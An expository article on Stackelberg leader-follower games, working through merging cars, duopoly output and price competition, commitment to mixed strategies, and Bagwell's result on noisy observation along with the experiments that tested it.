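# Stackelberg leader-follower games: who commits first, hidden information, and the limits for safety

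## Leaders, followers and the order of moves

A Stackelberg game, or leader-follower game, is a model in which two players choose one after the other. The leader commits to a choice, and the follower observes it and then responds. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg set out the model in 1934, in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (*Market Structure and Equilibrium*), to describe a market in which one firm fixes its output before its rival does. Economists still teach it in that form. Security planners now also use it to schedule patrols that an attacker may be watching, and engineers use it for cars that merge into traffic and for fleets of drones.

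The model now belongs to game theory, a branch of mathematics that came ten years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* credits the field to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work. Game theory deals with situations in which a player can do well only by anticipating what others will do. For example, kicking a rock down a hill requires knowing the rock's mass and the slope of the ground, while trying to kick a person down the hill also requires considering what that person expects and how they will react.

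Stackelberg's model adds an order of moves, in which one player goes first and the other responds. The value of the first move to each player varies from game to game much more than the phrase "first-mover advantage" suggests.

### Two cars, one gap

Two cars approach a stretch of road with room for one. Each car, meaning whoever or whatever drives it, is a player with two options, Go and Yield. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. In each cell below, the first number is Car 1's payoff and the second is Car 2's.

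| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **Car 1 yields** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

If both cars go, they crash. If one goes and the other yields, the first gets through at once and the second loses almost nothing. If both yield, they stand still and each loses a little. A face-off is any outcome in which both cars make the same choice, whether they crash or stand still.

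A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Car 2 goes, Car 1 gets −10 by going and 0 by yielding, so it should yield. If Car 2 yields, Car 1 gets 1 by going and −1 by yielding, so it should go. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Car 2, and each car's best response is to do the opposite of the other.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. With payoffs $u_1$ and $u_2$, the pair $(x^*, y^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if $u_1(x^*, y^*) \ge u_1(x, y^*)$ for every option $x$ of the first player and $u_2(x^*, y^*) \ge u_2(x^*, y)$ for every option $y$ of the second. The two cars have two equilibria in definite ("pure") choices, one where Car 1 goes and Car 2 yields, and one where Car 2 goes and Car 1 yields. Each car prefers the equilibrium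 in which it goes, and nothing in the table favours one over the other.

There is also a third equilibrium, in which both cars choose at random. Suppose Car 2 goes with probability *p*. Then Car 1 can expect

- from going: −10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 − 11*p*
- from yielding: 0*p* − 1(1 − *p*) = *p* − 1

Car 1 is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at *p* = 1/6. By symmetry, Car 1 must also go with probability 1/6. The cars then crash in 1 case out of 36, both yield in 25, and exactly one gets through in only 10. Each car's expected payoff is 1/6 − 1 = −5/6.

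The mixed equilibrium is worse for both cars than either pure equilibrium, even for the car that yields. It is also no better than what a car could secure without predicting what the other driver will do, since a car that goes with probability 1/12 gets −5/6 on average whatever the other does. But it is the only one of the three equilibria in which the two cars use the same strategy, so it is a natural guess about what happens when neither has any reason to expect the other to give way.

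The pure equilibria depend only on how each car ranks the outcomes, while the mixed one also depends on the sizes of the payoffs. If a crash is ten times worse, at −100, the pure equilibria don't change, but the probability of going in the mixed equilibrium drops from 1/6 to 1/51, so crashes become very rare and both cars almost always wait.

### What "simultaneous" means

Game theorists call the situation above a simultaneous-move game. The name is misleading because it refers to what the players know when they choose, not to the timing of their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns. One may commit to its plan months before the other, but if neither knows the other's plan when it decides, the game is simultaneous. Similarly, if Car 1's driver decides two seconds early while hidden behind a hedge, Car 2's driver has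 learned nothing and faces the same table as before.

A payoff table of this kind doesn't show the order of play or who can see what, so one table can represent several different games. Game theorists show the order by drawing a tree. The first player's options branch from the root, the second player's options branch from each of those, and the payoffs are at the tips. Once one player can see the other's move, the analysis requires the tree.

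### One car commits first

Suppose Car 1 commits to Go or Yield in full view of Car 2. The standard way to solve the game is backward induction, which starts from the last move and works back to the first. Car 2 moves last, and it yields if Car 1 goes, which gives Car 1 a payoff of 1 and Car 2 a payoff of 0. If Car 1 yields, Car 2 goes, and the payoffs are reversed. Car 1 can predict these responses, so it is choosing between a payoff of 1 for going and 0 for yielding. It therefore goes, and Car 2 yields, which avoids a crash.

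The leader clearly gains from moving first. The follower gets 0, the worse of the two pure-equilibrium payoffs, but this is still more than the −5/6 it could expect if both cars randomised. In this game, an agreed order of moves therefore benefits even the car that goes second, because it prevents face-offs.

A threat by the follower works only if the follower can bind itself before the leader moves, in which case it becomes the leader. Suppose Car 2's driver only announces beforehand that they will go no matter what. If Car 1's driver believes this, their best move is to yield. The pair "Car 1 yields, Car 2 goes whatever it sees" is a Nash equilibrium, because Car 1 would get −10 by going and Car 2 already has its best outcome. But if Car 1 did go, the plan would require Car 2 to drive into a moving car for −10 when it could wait for 0. Backward induction rules out the plan because it allows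 only steps that the player would still want to take when the moment came.

In the two-car game the leader's commitment settles which of the existing equilibria the cars end up in. It can do more than that. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through this small game, in which the first player picks Up or Down and the second picks Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
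| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

When neither player sees the other's choice, the first player should pick Up, which gives it 1 instead of 0 if the second player picks Left and 3 instead of 2 if the second player picks Right. The second player knows this and picks Left. Both get 1, and this is the only equilibrium. If the first player instead leads by visibly committing to Down, the second player prefers Right, and the payoffs are 2 for the leader and 1 for the second player. Commitment doubles the leader's payoff, although it would never choose Down in the simultaneous game.

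The outcome (Down, Right) is not a Nash equilibrium of the table, because once the second player has gone Right, the first would gain by switching to Up and collecting 3. Conitzer points out that merely saying "I will play Down" therefore achieves nothing, since the second player sees the temptation, ignores the statement and plays Left. In the car example, by contrast, a car that has gone while the other yields would gain nothing by taking the move back. A commitment can therefore hold because its maker cannot undo it or because its maker has no incentive to, and only the first reason is available in Conitzer's game.

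*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, in a two-player game with no accidental ties in its payoffs, if the leader's best possible commitment is a definite choice, then that choice and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The car example meets this condition, but Conitzer's game does not, because its leader can do better still by committing to a random plan.

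### The definition

Write $x$ for the leader's choice from a set $X$ and $y$ for the follower's choice from a set $Y$, with payoffs $u_L(x, y)$ and $u_F(x, y)$. For now, suppose the follower has exactly one best response to each $x$, and call it $b(x)$:

$$b(x) = \arg\max_{y \in Y} u_F(x, y)$$

A Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ such that

$$x^* \in \arg\max_{x \in X} u_L(x, b(x)), \qquad y^* = b(x^*)$$

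The follower's maximisation is nested inside the leader's. To find the best $x$, the leader has to solve the follower's problem for every $x$ it considers. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation.

In a Nash equilibrium of a simultaneous game, the first player chooses its best response to the other player's choice, which it treats as fixed. A Stackelberg leader instead treats the follower's response function $b$ as fixed, and accounts for how its own choice of $x$ changes $y = b(x)$.

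Sometimes the follower has several best responses. Then $b(x)$ is not a single choice, and the definition needs a set:

$$B(x) = \{\, y \in Y : u_F(x, y) \ge u_F(x, y') \text{ for all } y' \in Y \,\}$$

The follower does not care which member of $B(x)$ it picks. The leader may care a great deal. Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva (2026), in *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages*, name the two standard conventions. In the strong, or optimistic, version the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the leader solves

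$$\max_{x \in X} \; \max_{y \in B(x)} u_L(x, y)$$

In the weak, or pessimistic, version the follower breaks ties against the leader, and the leader solves

$$\max_{x \in X} \; \min_{y \in B(x)} u_L(x, y)$$

The strong and weak versions can give the leader very different payoffs. Suppose Car 2 is replaced by a heavy truck whose driver gets 0 from either crashing or waiting, and all other payoffs stay the same. If the car commits to Go, the truck driver is indifferent between Go and Yield. Under the strong version the truck yields, so the car goes and gets 1. Under the weak version the truck goes, so the car would get −10 by going and instead yields for a payoff of 0. If the car relies on the strong version but the truck goes, the car gets −10.

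This often happens only because of exact coincidences among the payoffs. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that when leaders may commit to random plans, the payoffs they can get in equilibrium form an interval. In generic games, which have no such coincidences, the interval shrinks to a single value, so in most games the strong and weak versions agree on what leading is worth. In the truck game, however, the interval runs from 0 to 1, and no small adjustment by the car helps, because the truck driver strictly prefers to go as soon as there is any chance that the car will yield.

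The right convention for ties depends on who the follower is. Petruzziello and colleagues model a fleet of drones in which an attacker has hijacked one. The other drones lead by taking up positions around it, and the attacker responds with a command to the hijacked drone. Petruzziello and colleagues use a worst-case rule for ties, which suits this problem because the leaders can't expect an adversary to break ties in their favour.

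### Stackelberg's two firms

In the original application, the players are two firms that sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output, and production costs nothing.

In the simultaneous version, which economists call Cournot competition, Firm 1 earns $q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2)$ if Firm 2 produces $q_2$. Firm 1 earns the most at $q_1 = (12 - q_2)/2$, and Firm 2's best response has the same form. Both equations hold only when each firm produces 4, so the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

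Now let Firm 1 choose first, in the open. Firm 2 will respond with $(12 - q_1)/2$, so every unit that Firm 1 adds causes Firm 2 to drop half a unit. Substituting that response into Firm 1's profit gives

$$q_1\left(12 - q_1 - \frac{12 - q_1}{2}\right) = \frac{q_1(12 - q_1)}{2}$$

which is largest at $q_1 = 6$. Firm 2 responds with 3, the price is 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. The neighbouring choices show how the leader gets there:

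| Leader's output | Follower's response | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |

If Firm 2 had kept its output at 4, raising Firm 1's output from 4 to 5 would have cut Firm 1's profit from 16 to 15. The increase is profitable for a leader only because the follower responds by producing less.

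The proportions do not depend on these particular numbers. Lecture slides from the University of Pisa's *Algorithmic game theory* (2025) solve the general case, with price *T* − *Q* and a cost of *c* per unit, and find outputs of (*T* − *c*)/2 for the leader and (*T* − *c*)/4 for the follower. The leader produces twice as much and, since both firms have the same price and costs, earns twice as much. Most of the gap in earnings comes from the follower's loss. In the example, the leader gains 2 compared with simultaneous choice, while the follower loses 7. Together the firms earn 27 instead of 32, and buyers get more of the product at a lower price.

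Firm 2 is worse off here because it sees Firm 1's output of 6 and can do nothing better than accommodate it. If Firm 2 could not see that output, and Firm 1 knew this, each firm would again produce 4 and Firm 2 would again earn 16. Open Yale Courses' *Backward induction*, a lecture on the same model, concludes that the advantage comes from commitment and from what the players know, not from timing itself. Extra information can harm the player who has it if other players know that it has it.

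### When it is better to go second

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the sides agree and loses 1 if they differ. When they move simultaneously, each player shows heads half the time, and both expect 0. If the matcher has to move first and commit to a definite choice, the other player shows the opposite side. The matcher then loses 1 every time, so it would lead only if forced to.

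A chase has the same structure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits on the far side of one of them. If the pursuer can see in advance which bridge the fugitive will choose, he can wait there, so the fugitive has no good choice.

Moving first helps a firm but hurts a fugitive, and the difference depends on whether the simultaneous game has a Nash equilibrium in definite choices. Suppose it has one, and the follower's part in it is the only best response to the leader's. If the leader commits to its own part, the follower will play the other, and the leader will get its equilibrium payoff. The leader would commit to something else only if it expected more, so leading cannot leave it worse off than that equilibrium would. This argument does not apply to matching pennies, which has no equilibrium in definite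 choices.

The loss also depends on the leader having to commit to a definite choice. If the matcher could commit to a fair coin toss, and the other player knew the odds but not the result, the matcher's expected payoff would return to 0. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove more generally that when leaders can commit to random plans, their equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as their Nash payoffs in the simultaneous game.

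A leader can gain from moving first and still do worse than the follower. Price competition is the standard example. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products and have no costs. Each firm's unit sales equal 4 minus its own price plus its rival's price, so its best response is to charge half the sum of 4 and its rival's price. If they choose simultaneously, both charge 4, sell 4 units and earn 16, the same profit as in the output game. If Firm 1 leads, it charges 6 and Firm 2 undercuts it by charging 5. Firm 1 then sells 3 units and earns 18, while Firm 2 sells 5 and earns 25.

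The leader earns 18 in both games, while the follower earns 9 when the firms choose outputs and 25 when they choose prices. If the leader expands its output, the follower cuts its own. If the leader raises its price, the follower raises its price too, but by less, so it benefits from weaker competition and also gains customers. Esther Gal-Or's *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985) showed that this holds generally for two identical firms. The first mover earns more when best responses slope downward, as they do with outputs, and the second mover earns more when they slope upward, as they usually do with prices.

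*Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that, in a broad class of games, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned in the simultaneous game. This rules out mild cases in which the follower gains a little from the sequence and the leader gains more. The class covers symmetric two-firm games with a single symmetric Nash equilibrium in which, along a firm's own best responses, its payoff moves steadily in one direction as the rival's choice rises. The two examples above illustrate the two outcomes. In one, the follower earns 25 and the leader 18, and in the other, the follower earns 9, compared with 16 in the simultaneous game. An earlier version of the paper, von Stengel (2003), concludes that firms left to settle the order themselves will have trouble doing so, since they want the same role.

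The two cars lie outside this class because a car's payoff from its best response does not move in only one direction. As the probability that the other car goes rises from 0 to 1, this payoff falls from 1 to −5/6 and then rises to 0. The cars still have the same problem, since the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 0, and each would prefer to lead.

### What the model takes for granted

The neat solutions above rest on five assumptions, and each can fail on an ordinary road.

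- **The players agree on who leads.** Backward induction starts from a known order of moves. If both cars take themselves for the leader, both go and each gets −10. If both take themselves for the follower, both yield and each gets −1.
- **The follower sees the first move before it chooses, and the leader knows that it will.** Without this the game is simultaneous again, however early the leader acted. The two firms go back to 4 and 4, and the cars go back to three equilibria with no way to pick one.
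- **The first move binds.** Conitzer states the requirement flatly: the leader cannot backtrack. The cars can do with less, since a car that has gone is content to keep going while the other yields. Stackelberg's leader cannot. Once its rival has settled on 3, it would rather produce 4.5 than 6 and earn 20.25 instead of 18. Half-measures are risky too. *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, a discussion paper, considers leaders who can commit only to staying within some set of options. If those sets divide the leader's range into neat adjoining intervals, its payoff stays between the simultaneous one and the full Stackelberg one. With other arrangements it can fall below the lowest payoff that the leader would have had in the simultaneous game.
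- **The leader knows the follower's payoffs.** The function $b$ comes straight out of $u_F$, and an error there passes directly into the leader's choice. A car that mistakes the indifferent truck for an ordinary car will go, and may get −10.
- **The follower optimises.** It has to notice the move, work out its best response and carry it out. Let *r* be the probability that Car 2 yields when it sees Car 1 go. Going is then worth *r* − 10(1 − *r*) = 11*r* − 10 to Car 1. Yielding is worth 0, if Car 2 can at least be relied on to take a free road. Car 1 should go only if *r* is above 10/11, so a follower who fails to respond one time in ten is already enough to make the leader's "winning" move a mistake.

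## When the follower cannot fully see the leader's choice

So far the follower has seen either everything or nothing, but most real followers see something in between. A burglar who watches a street for a month learns how often the patrol comes past but not whether it will come tonight, and the patrol gains from that uncertainty. A driver in heavy rain may mistake a car that is pulling out for one that is standing still, in which case the driver pulling out may lose the whole benefit of going first.

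### Showing the odds and hiding the draw

A player who picks among options at random, with fixed probabilities, is using a mixed strategy. A leader can commit to one. The follower then learns the probabilities before it responds, but not which option came up. To see what this is worth, take Conitzer's small game from the previous section and add 1 to each of the leader's payoffs, which changes nobody's incentives:

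| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

As before, simultaneous choice leads to Up and Left, which now gives the leader 2, and an open commitment to Down leads the follower to choose Right, which gives the leader 3. If the leader instead commits to playing Up with probability *p*, the follower expects *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so Right is a best response as long as *p* is at most 1/2. When the follower chooses Right, the leader expects 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*, which reaches its maximum of 3.5 at *p* = 1/2.

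When the leader commits to Down, the follower prefers Right by a full point, which is more than the leader needs. The leader can therefore play Up half the time. At exactly 1/2 the follower is indifferent, so the leader relies on the follower breaking the tie in the leader's favour, but the leader loses little by avoiding the tie. If the leader plays Up with probability *p* = 0.49, the follower strictly prefers Right and the leader still gets 3.49.

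The leader must keep the draw secret. A follower who could see the draw would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and the leader would average 2.5, less than it gets from committing to Down. The leader must also be bound to the odds, because once the follower has settled on Right, the leader would prefer to go Up every time. The follower therefore needs a reason to believe the leader will keep to the odds, such as a long record of past draws. Two cars that meet once have no such record, and they have no use for a random plan because committing to Go already gives the leader 1, the highest payoff in the table.

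### How to find the best random plan

There are infinitely many mixed strategies, so the leader can't check them one by one. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm studied this problem in 2006, and the standard solution starts from the follower's side. The leader supposes that the follower will give a particular reply $y$, and looks for the best probabilities $p_x$ that make $y$ a best response:

$$\max_{p} \sum_x p_x\, u_L(x, y)$$

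$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_x p_x\, u_F(x, y) \ge \sum_x p_x\, u_F(x, y') \ \text{ for every } y', \qquad \sum_x p_x = 1, \quad p_x \ge 0$$

This is a linear program, in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns, and computers can solve it quickly. The leader solves one program for each reply the follower could give and chooses the plan with the highest payoff. In the game above, the program for Left requires *p* ≥ 1/2 and maximises 1 + *p*, which gives 2. The program for Right requires *p* ≤ 1/2 and maximises 3 + *p*, which gives 3.5, so the leader chooses *p* = 1/2.

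The method assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) states that the leader's loss can be arbitrarily large if this assumption is wrong. With one leader and one follower, the pessimistic version, in which the follower breaks ties against the leader, can also be solved in a reasonable time, though the procedure is considerably more complicated.

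A leader that commits to an optimal mixed strategy never gets less than it would in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because it could always commit to its own part of that equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir's result extends this guarantee to correlated equilibria, in which a device such as a traffic light randomly picks a pair of choices and tells each player its own part, and each player wants to obey. A fair traffic light would give each of the two cars an average of 1/2, less than the 1 the leader gets by committing.

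*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* gives an easy proof that a leader that commits can do at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. It merges the separate programs into one, where the unknowns are the probabilities of each pair of choices, as if the leader drew a pair and told the follower its part. The follower must want to obey, but the leader needs no such constraint because it is already committed. A correlated equilibrium has to satisfy both players' constraints, so every correlated equilibrium is among the options the leader can choose from.

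Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, let the leader also promise payments that depend on the outcome. They find fast methods for some versions of the problem and prove others computationally hard. Promises wouldn't help in the game above. Raising the probability of Up reduces the follower's payoff from Right and raises its payoff from Left by the same amount, so the leader would have to pay twice what it gained.

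### Bagwell's noise

In the games discussed so far, the follower sees the leader's plan perfectly, even if the plan is random. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) separated two assumptions that are usually made together, that one player moves first and that the other sees the move exactly. He concluded that even slight noise in the observation removes the first-mover advantage, although economists had long treated small observation errors as harmless.

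Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's own example. Two firms choose between two levels of output. For each firm, S is what it would produce in the Stackelberg equilibrium and C is what it would produce in Cournot competition, when neither sees the other's choice. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
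| **Leader: C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the simultaneous game, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to C is also C, so both get 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice, it makes the same choice, so the leader chooses S and gets 5.

Now add a little noise. The follower receives a signal, *s* or *c*, which matches the leader's choice with probability 1 − ε and is wrong with probability ε. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the leader definitely chooses S. In equilibrium the follower's expectations are correct, so it is certain of S before any signal arrives. If it then receives *c*, it has to decide whether the leader has done something unexpected or the signal is wrong. With a prior probability π that the leader chose S, Bayes' rule gives

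$$P(S \mid c) = \frac{\pi\varepsilon}{\pi\varepsilon + (1-\pi)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

When π = 1, this equals 1 for any ε above zero, so the follower attributes the signal to error and chooses S anyway. But if the follower always chooses S, the leader can get 6 instead of 5 by switching to C. There is therefore no equilibrium with π = 1.

An equilibrium in which the leader definitely chooses C does not have this problem. The follower expects C, so it treats any *s* as an error and chooses C, and the leader's best response is also C. The only equilibrium in definite choices is therefore the one from the simultaneous game, whether the signal is wrong one time in ten or one time in a million. The argument fails when ε = 0, because the formula becomes 0/0 when π = 1 and a follower who sees *c* can't explain it as an error.

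The same is true of other games. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, state that if the follower has a single best response to each of the leader's choices, the pure equilibria when the follower's observation is noisy are exactly those of the simultaneous game. In Bagwell's example, the noise raises the follower's payoff from 2 to 4 because the leader can no longer influence the follower's choice by committing first.

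### Two cars in the rain

Noise matters less in the two-car game. Suppose Car 1 moves first and Car 2 sees its move correctly with probability 1 − ε. If Car 2 is certain that Car 1 will go, it yields even when Car 1 appears to be waiting. Car 1's best response to a car that always yields is to go, which gives it a payoff of 1. So the outcome the leader prefers is still an equilibrium.

Noise also allows another equilibrium. If Car 2 is certain that Car 1 will yield, it goes even when Car 1 appears to be moving, so Car 1 does best to yield. Backward induction ruled this out under perfect observation, because Car 2 would not drive into a car it could see in the gap. But Car 2 never knows from a noisy signal that Car 1 is in the gap, so it can dismiss a signal that conflicts with its firm expectation. The leader's preferred outcome is therefore possible but not guaranteed, and moving first does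 not by itself determine which equilibrium the cars reach.

A mixed equilibrium also exists if the noise is below 10%, but it doesn't help the leader. With 1% noise, Car 1 goes about once in 500 encounters in this equilibrium.

A car that goes while the other yields would gain nothing by changing its move. Its commitment is part of a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so it remains an equilibrium when observation is noisy. Bagwell's leader, by contrast, would gain by switching from S to C if the follower's response stayed the same, so its choice of S is not part of a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Even with perfect observation, the leader could do better than S by committing to an even mix of S and C, which would be worth 5.5.

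Car 2 may instead trust its observation and do the opposite of what it thinks Car 1 chose. Car 1 then gets an average of 1 − 11ε from going and −ε from yielding, so it should go only if Car 2 misreads it less than one time in ten. Bagwell's argument rules out a follower who behaves this way, at least when the follower can predict the leader's choice with certainty. A good part of the dispute over his result is about whether real followers behave this way.

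### Does the leader's advantage survive?

Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure equilibria, in which neither player randomizes. He noted that his example also has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small, but he emphasized the pure one. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) objected to this restriction, for which they saw no good justification. In the pure equilibrium, the follower ignores a surprising signal because it is certain of the leader's choice. If the leader sometimes chooses C, the follower can't be certain, so the signal becomes useful.

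The follower in Bagwell's game prefers S if it thinks S is more likely than C, and prefers C otherwise. Suppose the leader chooses S with probability 1 − ε. After *s*, the follower is confident of S and responds with S. After *c*, Bayes' rule gives it exactly even odds, because a real C and a misreported S are equally likely. It is therefore willing to randomise. The leader is willing to randomise too if the follower, after *c*, chooses S with probability

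$$z = \frac{1 - 4\varepsilon}{2 - 4\varepsilon}$$

This gives the following at three levels of noise:

| Noise (ε) | Leader chooses S | Follower chooses S after *c* | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 4.50 |

With less than 25% noise, the leader keeps more than half of its advantage over the simultaneous payoff of 4. Beyond 25%, *z* would have to be negative, so the equilibrium disappears. This agrees with Turocy's finding that the equilibrium requires a signal accuracy of at least 3/4. (A signal that is wrong at least three times in four also works, because the follower can infer the opposite.) *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the result to any number of players. Unless the payoffs contain special coincidences, small noise leaves at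 least one backward-induction outcome approximately in place.

Commitment therefore isn't necessarily worthless under noise, but there are several equilibria, and choosing among them requires an argument. Besides the Cournot equilibrium and the one in the table, there is a third, in which the leader chooses S with probability only ε and earns barely more than 4. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two earlier selection theories into one that picks the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome.

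Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, by contrast, mostly favored the Cournot equilibrium. They studied populations of players who adjust over time rather than perfectly rational players, using slightly different payoffs but the same structure. In the best-known model, the replicator dynamic, strategies that earn more than average spread. A population that starts near the Cournot equilibrium moves to it, and the range of starting points from which this happens does not vanish as the noise goes to zero. The population can circle the near-Stackelberg equilibrium without ever settling.

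In finite populations with rare random changes of strategy, the long-run outcome is Cournot if the population is larger than 1/ε, where ε is the noise level. With 1% noise, this means just over 100 players are enough. Only one of the processes that Oechssler and Schlag studied always leads to the Stackelberg outcome. In that process, players in an infinite population continuously switch to a best response to its current state, and Oechssler and Schlag consider the information this requires somewhat unrealistic. Their result is a serious problem for the view that learning will restore the leader's advantage, although the outcome clearly depends on how people learn.

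Bagwell's argument also assumes that the leader is perfectly predictable and carries out its choice without error. Oechssler and Schlag credit Adolph (1996) with showing that commitment regains its value if players also make mistakes in execution. Suppose a leader in Bagwell's game intends S but slips and produces C with probability δ. A follower who receives *c* compares the chance of a slip, δ(1 − ε), with the chance of a misreading, (1 − δ)ε. A slip is more likely exactly when δ is larger than ε. The follower then does best by acting on the signal, and the leader does best by intending S, provided that ε is below 1/4. The leader can therefore commit without deliberately randomising.

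Private information could have a similar effect. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* examines a leader who knows something the follower doesn't. For example, if the follower doesn't know the leader's costs, it can't predict the leader's output exactly, so it has a reason to take the signal into account.

### Missing a move, or paying to see it

With Bagwell's noise, the follower may see the wrong choice. Often the follower is more likely to see nothing, which harms the leader much less. Suppose that in his game the follower sees the leader's choice exactly with probability *w* and otherwise sees nothing. If the follower expects S, it chooses S when it sees nothing and responds correctly when it sees the leader's choice. Choosing S gives the leader 5, and switching to C gives it 4*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 2*w*, so the leader sticks to S if *w* is at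 least 1/2. The leader can therefore go unseen up to half the time and keep its whole advantage, because a follower that sees C can't dismiss it as an error.

Stackelberg's two firms from the previous section can choose any output, and the leader's advantage shrinks gradually as the follower becomes less likely to see the leader's choice. If the follower sees it with probability *w*, the leader's equilibrium output is 12/(3 − *w*). This is 4 if the follower never sees it, 4.8 if the follower sees it half the time and 6 if the follower always does. The leader's average profit is 16, 17.28 and 18 respectively.

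*The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, including Stackelberg's, if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader's choice, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as with no observation at all. In the two-firm game, suppose Firm 2 pays to look some of the time and otherwise produces a fixed amount. Firm 1's expected profit then has a single peak, so Firm 1 would choose exactly one output. Firm 2 can work out that output without looking, so it stops paying. Firm 1 knows that Firm 2 isn't looking, so it goes back to producing 4.

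This argument requires the leader to have a single best output, which may not be the case in games with only a few options. In Bagwell's two-by-two game, suppose looking reduces the follower's payoff by *k*. In one equilibrium, the leader chooses S with probability 1 − *k*, while the follower looks half the time and otherwise chooses S without looking. The leader still averages 5. *The Fragility of Commitment* also reports that the value of commitment returns if players are less than fully rational, for instance if they choose better options more often but not always.

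### The envelopes at Humboldt University

Huck and Müller put Bagwell's prediction to the test in Berlin in early 1998. A leader and a follower each chose S or C, under neutral labels, for these payoffs in German marks:

| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader: C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Huck and Müller recruited 120 economics undergraduates and assigned 40 to each of three conditions, with no noise, 1% noise and 10% noise. The students played five rounds, kept the same role throughout and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy conditions, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower responded to what was on the envelope and only then opened it.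 Huck and Müller later ran another session with 22 students, 10% noise and ten rounds.

| Condition | Leaders choosing S, first round | Leaders choosing S, last round | Both chose S, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% |
| 1% noise, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% |
| 10% noise, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% |
| 10% noise, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% |

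Bagwell's equilibrium has leaders in the noisy conditions choosing C, but over the rounds they moved away from it. His prediction fitted the first round with 10% noise fairly well, when most leaders chose C, but it fitted worse as the players gained experience. The oddest number in the table may be the 14 of 20 with no noise, the condition where the theory is most secure. Huck and Müller suspect that these students understood the game after two rounds and got bored.

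The followers' behaviour explains most of it. When the envelope showed *s*, they chose C in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%). Followers in the condition without noise, who knew that the leader had chosen S, chose C in 10.4% of cases. Followers who saw the noisy signal therefore treated it as accurate. With 10% noise, a leader facing such followers averages 4.48 marks from S and 3.52 from C, so leaders had good reason to learn to choose S.

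The followers had good reason to trust the signal. In the last round with 1% noise, one leader in 20 chose C, so a *c* on the envelope was true about 84% of the time, and believing it was the best response. Bagwell's follower can dismiss a surprising signal only because it is certain about the leader, and no one in the lecture room had grounds for that certainty. As with Adolph's slips, a little unpredictability in the leaders is enough to make the signal worth using.

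The students may have reached van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, but this is harder to establish. The leaders' choices in the last round are consistent with it, but so few followers received a *c* by then that Huck and Müller could not properly test the followers' side. Students following the rule of thumb "believe the envelope" would have produced much the same data. The journal version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), describes four variants of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

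Müller, in *The quality of the signal matters*, found that the quality of the signal steered the students towards the leader's preferred outcome, not the knowledge of who had moved first. Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006), in *Noisy leadership*, ran experiments in which followers saw the leader's action either perfectly or not at all. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their action, as the theory predicts, but their advantage was smaller than predicted. These experiments suggest that commitment has some value even when observation is imperfect. However, Huck and Müller gave each player only two options, and they thought larger sets of options might lead to an outcome between Stackelberg and Cournot.

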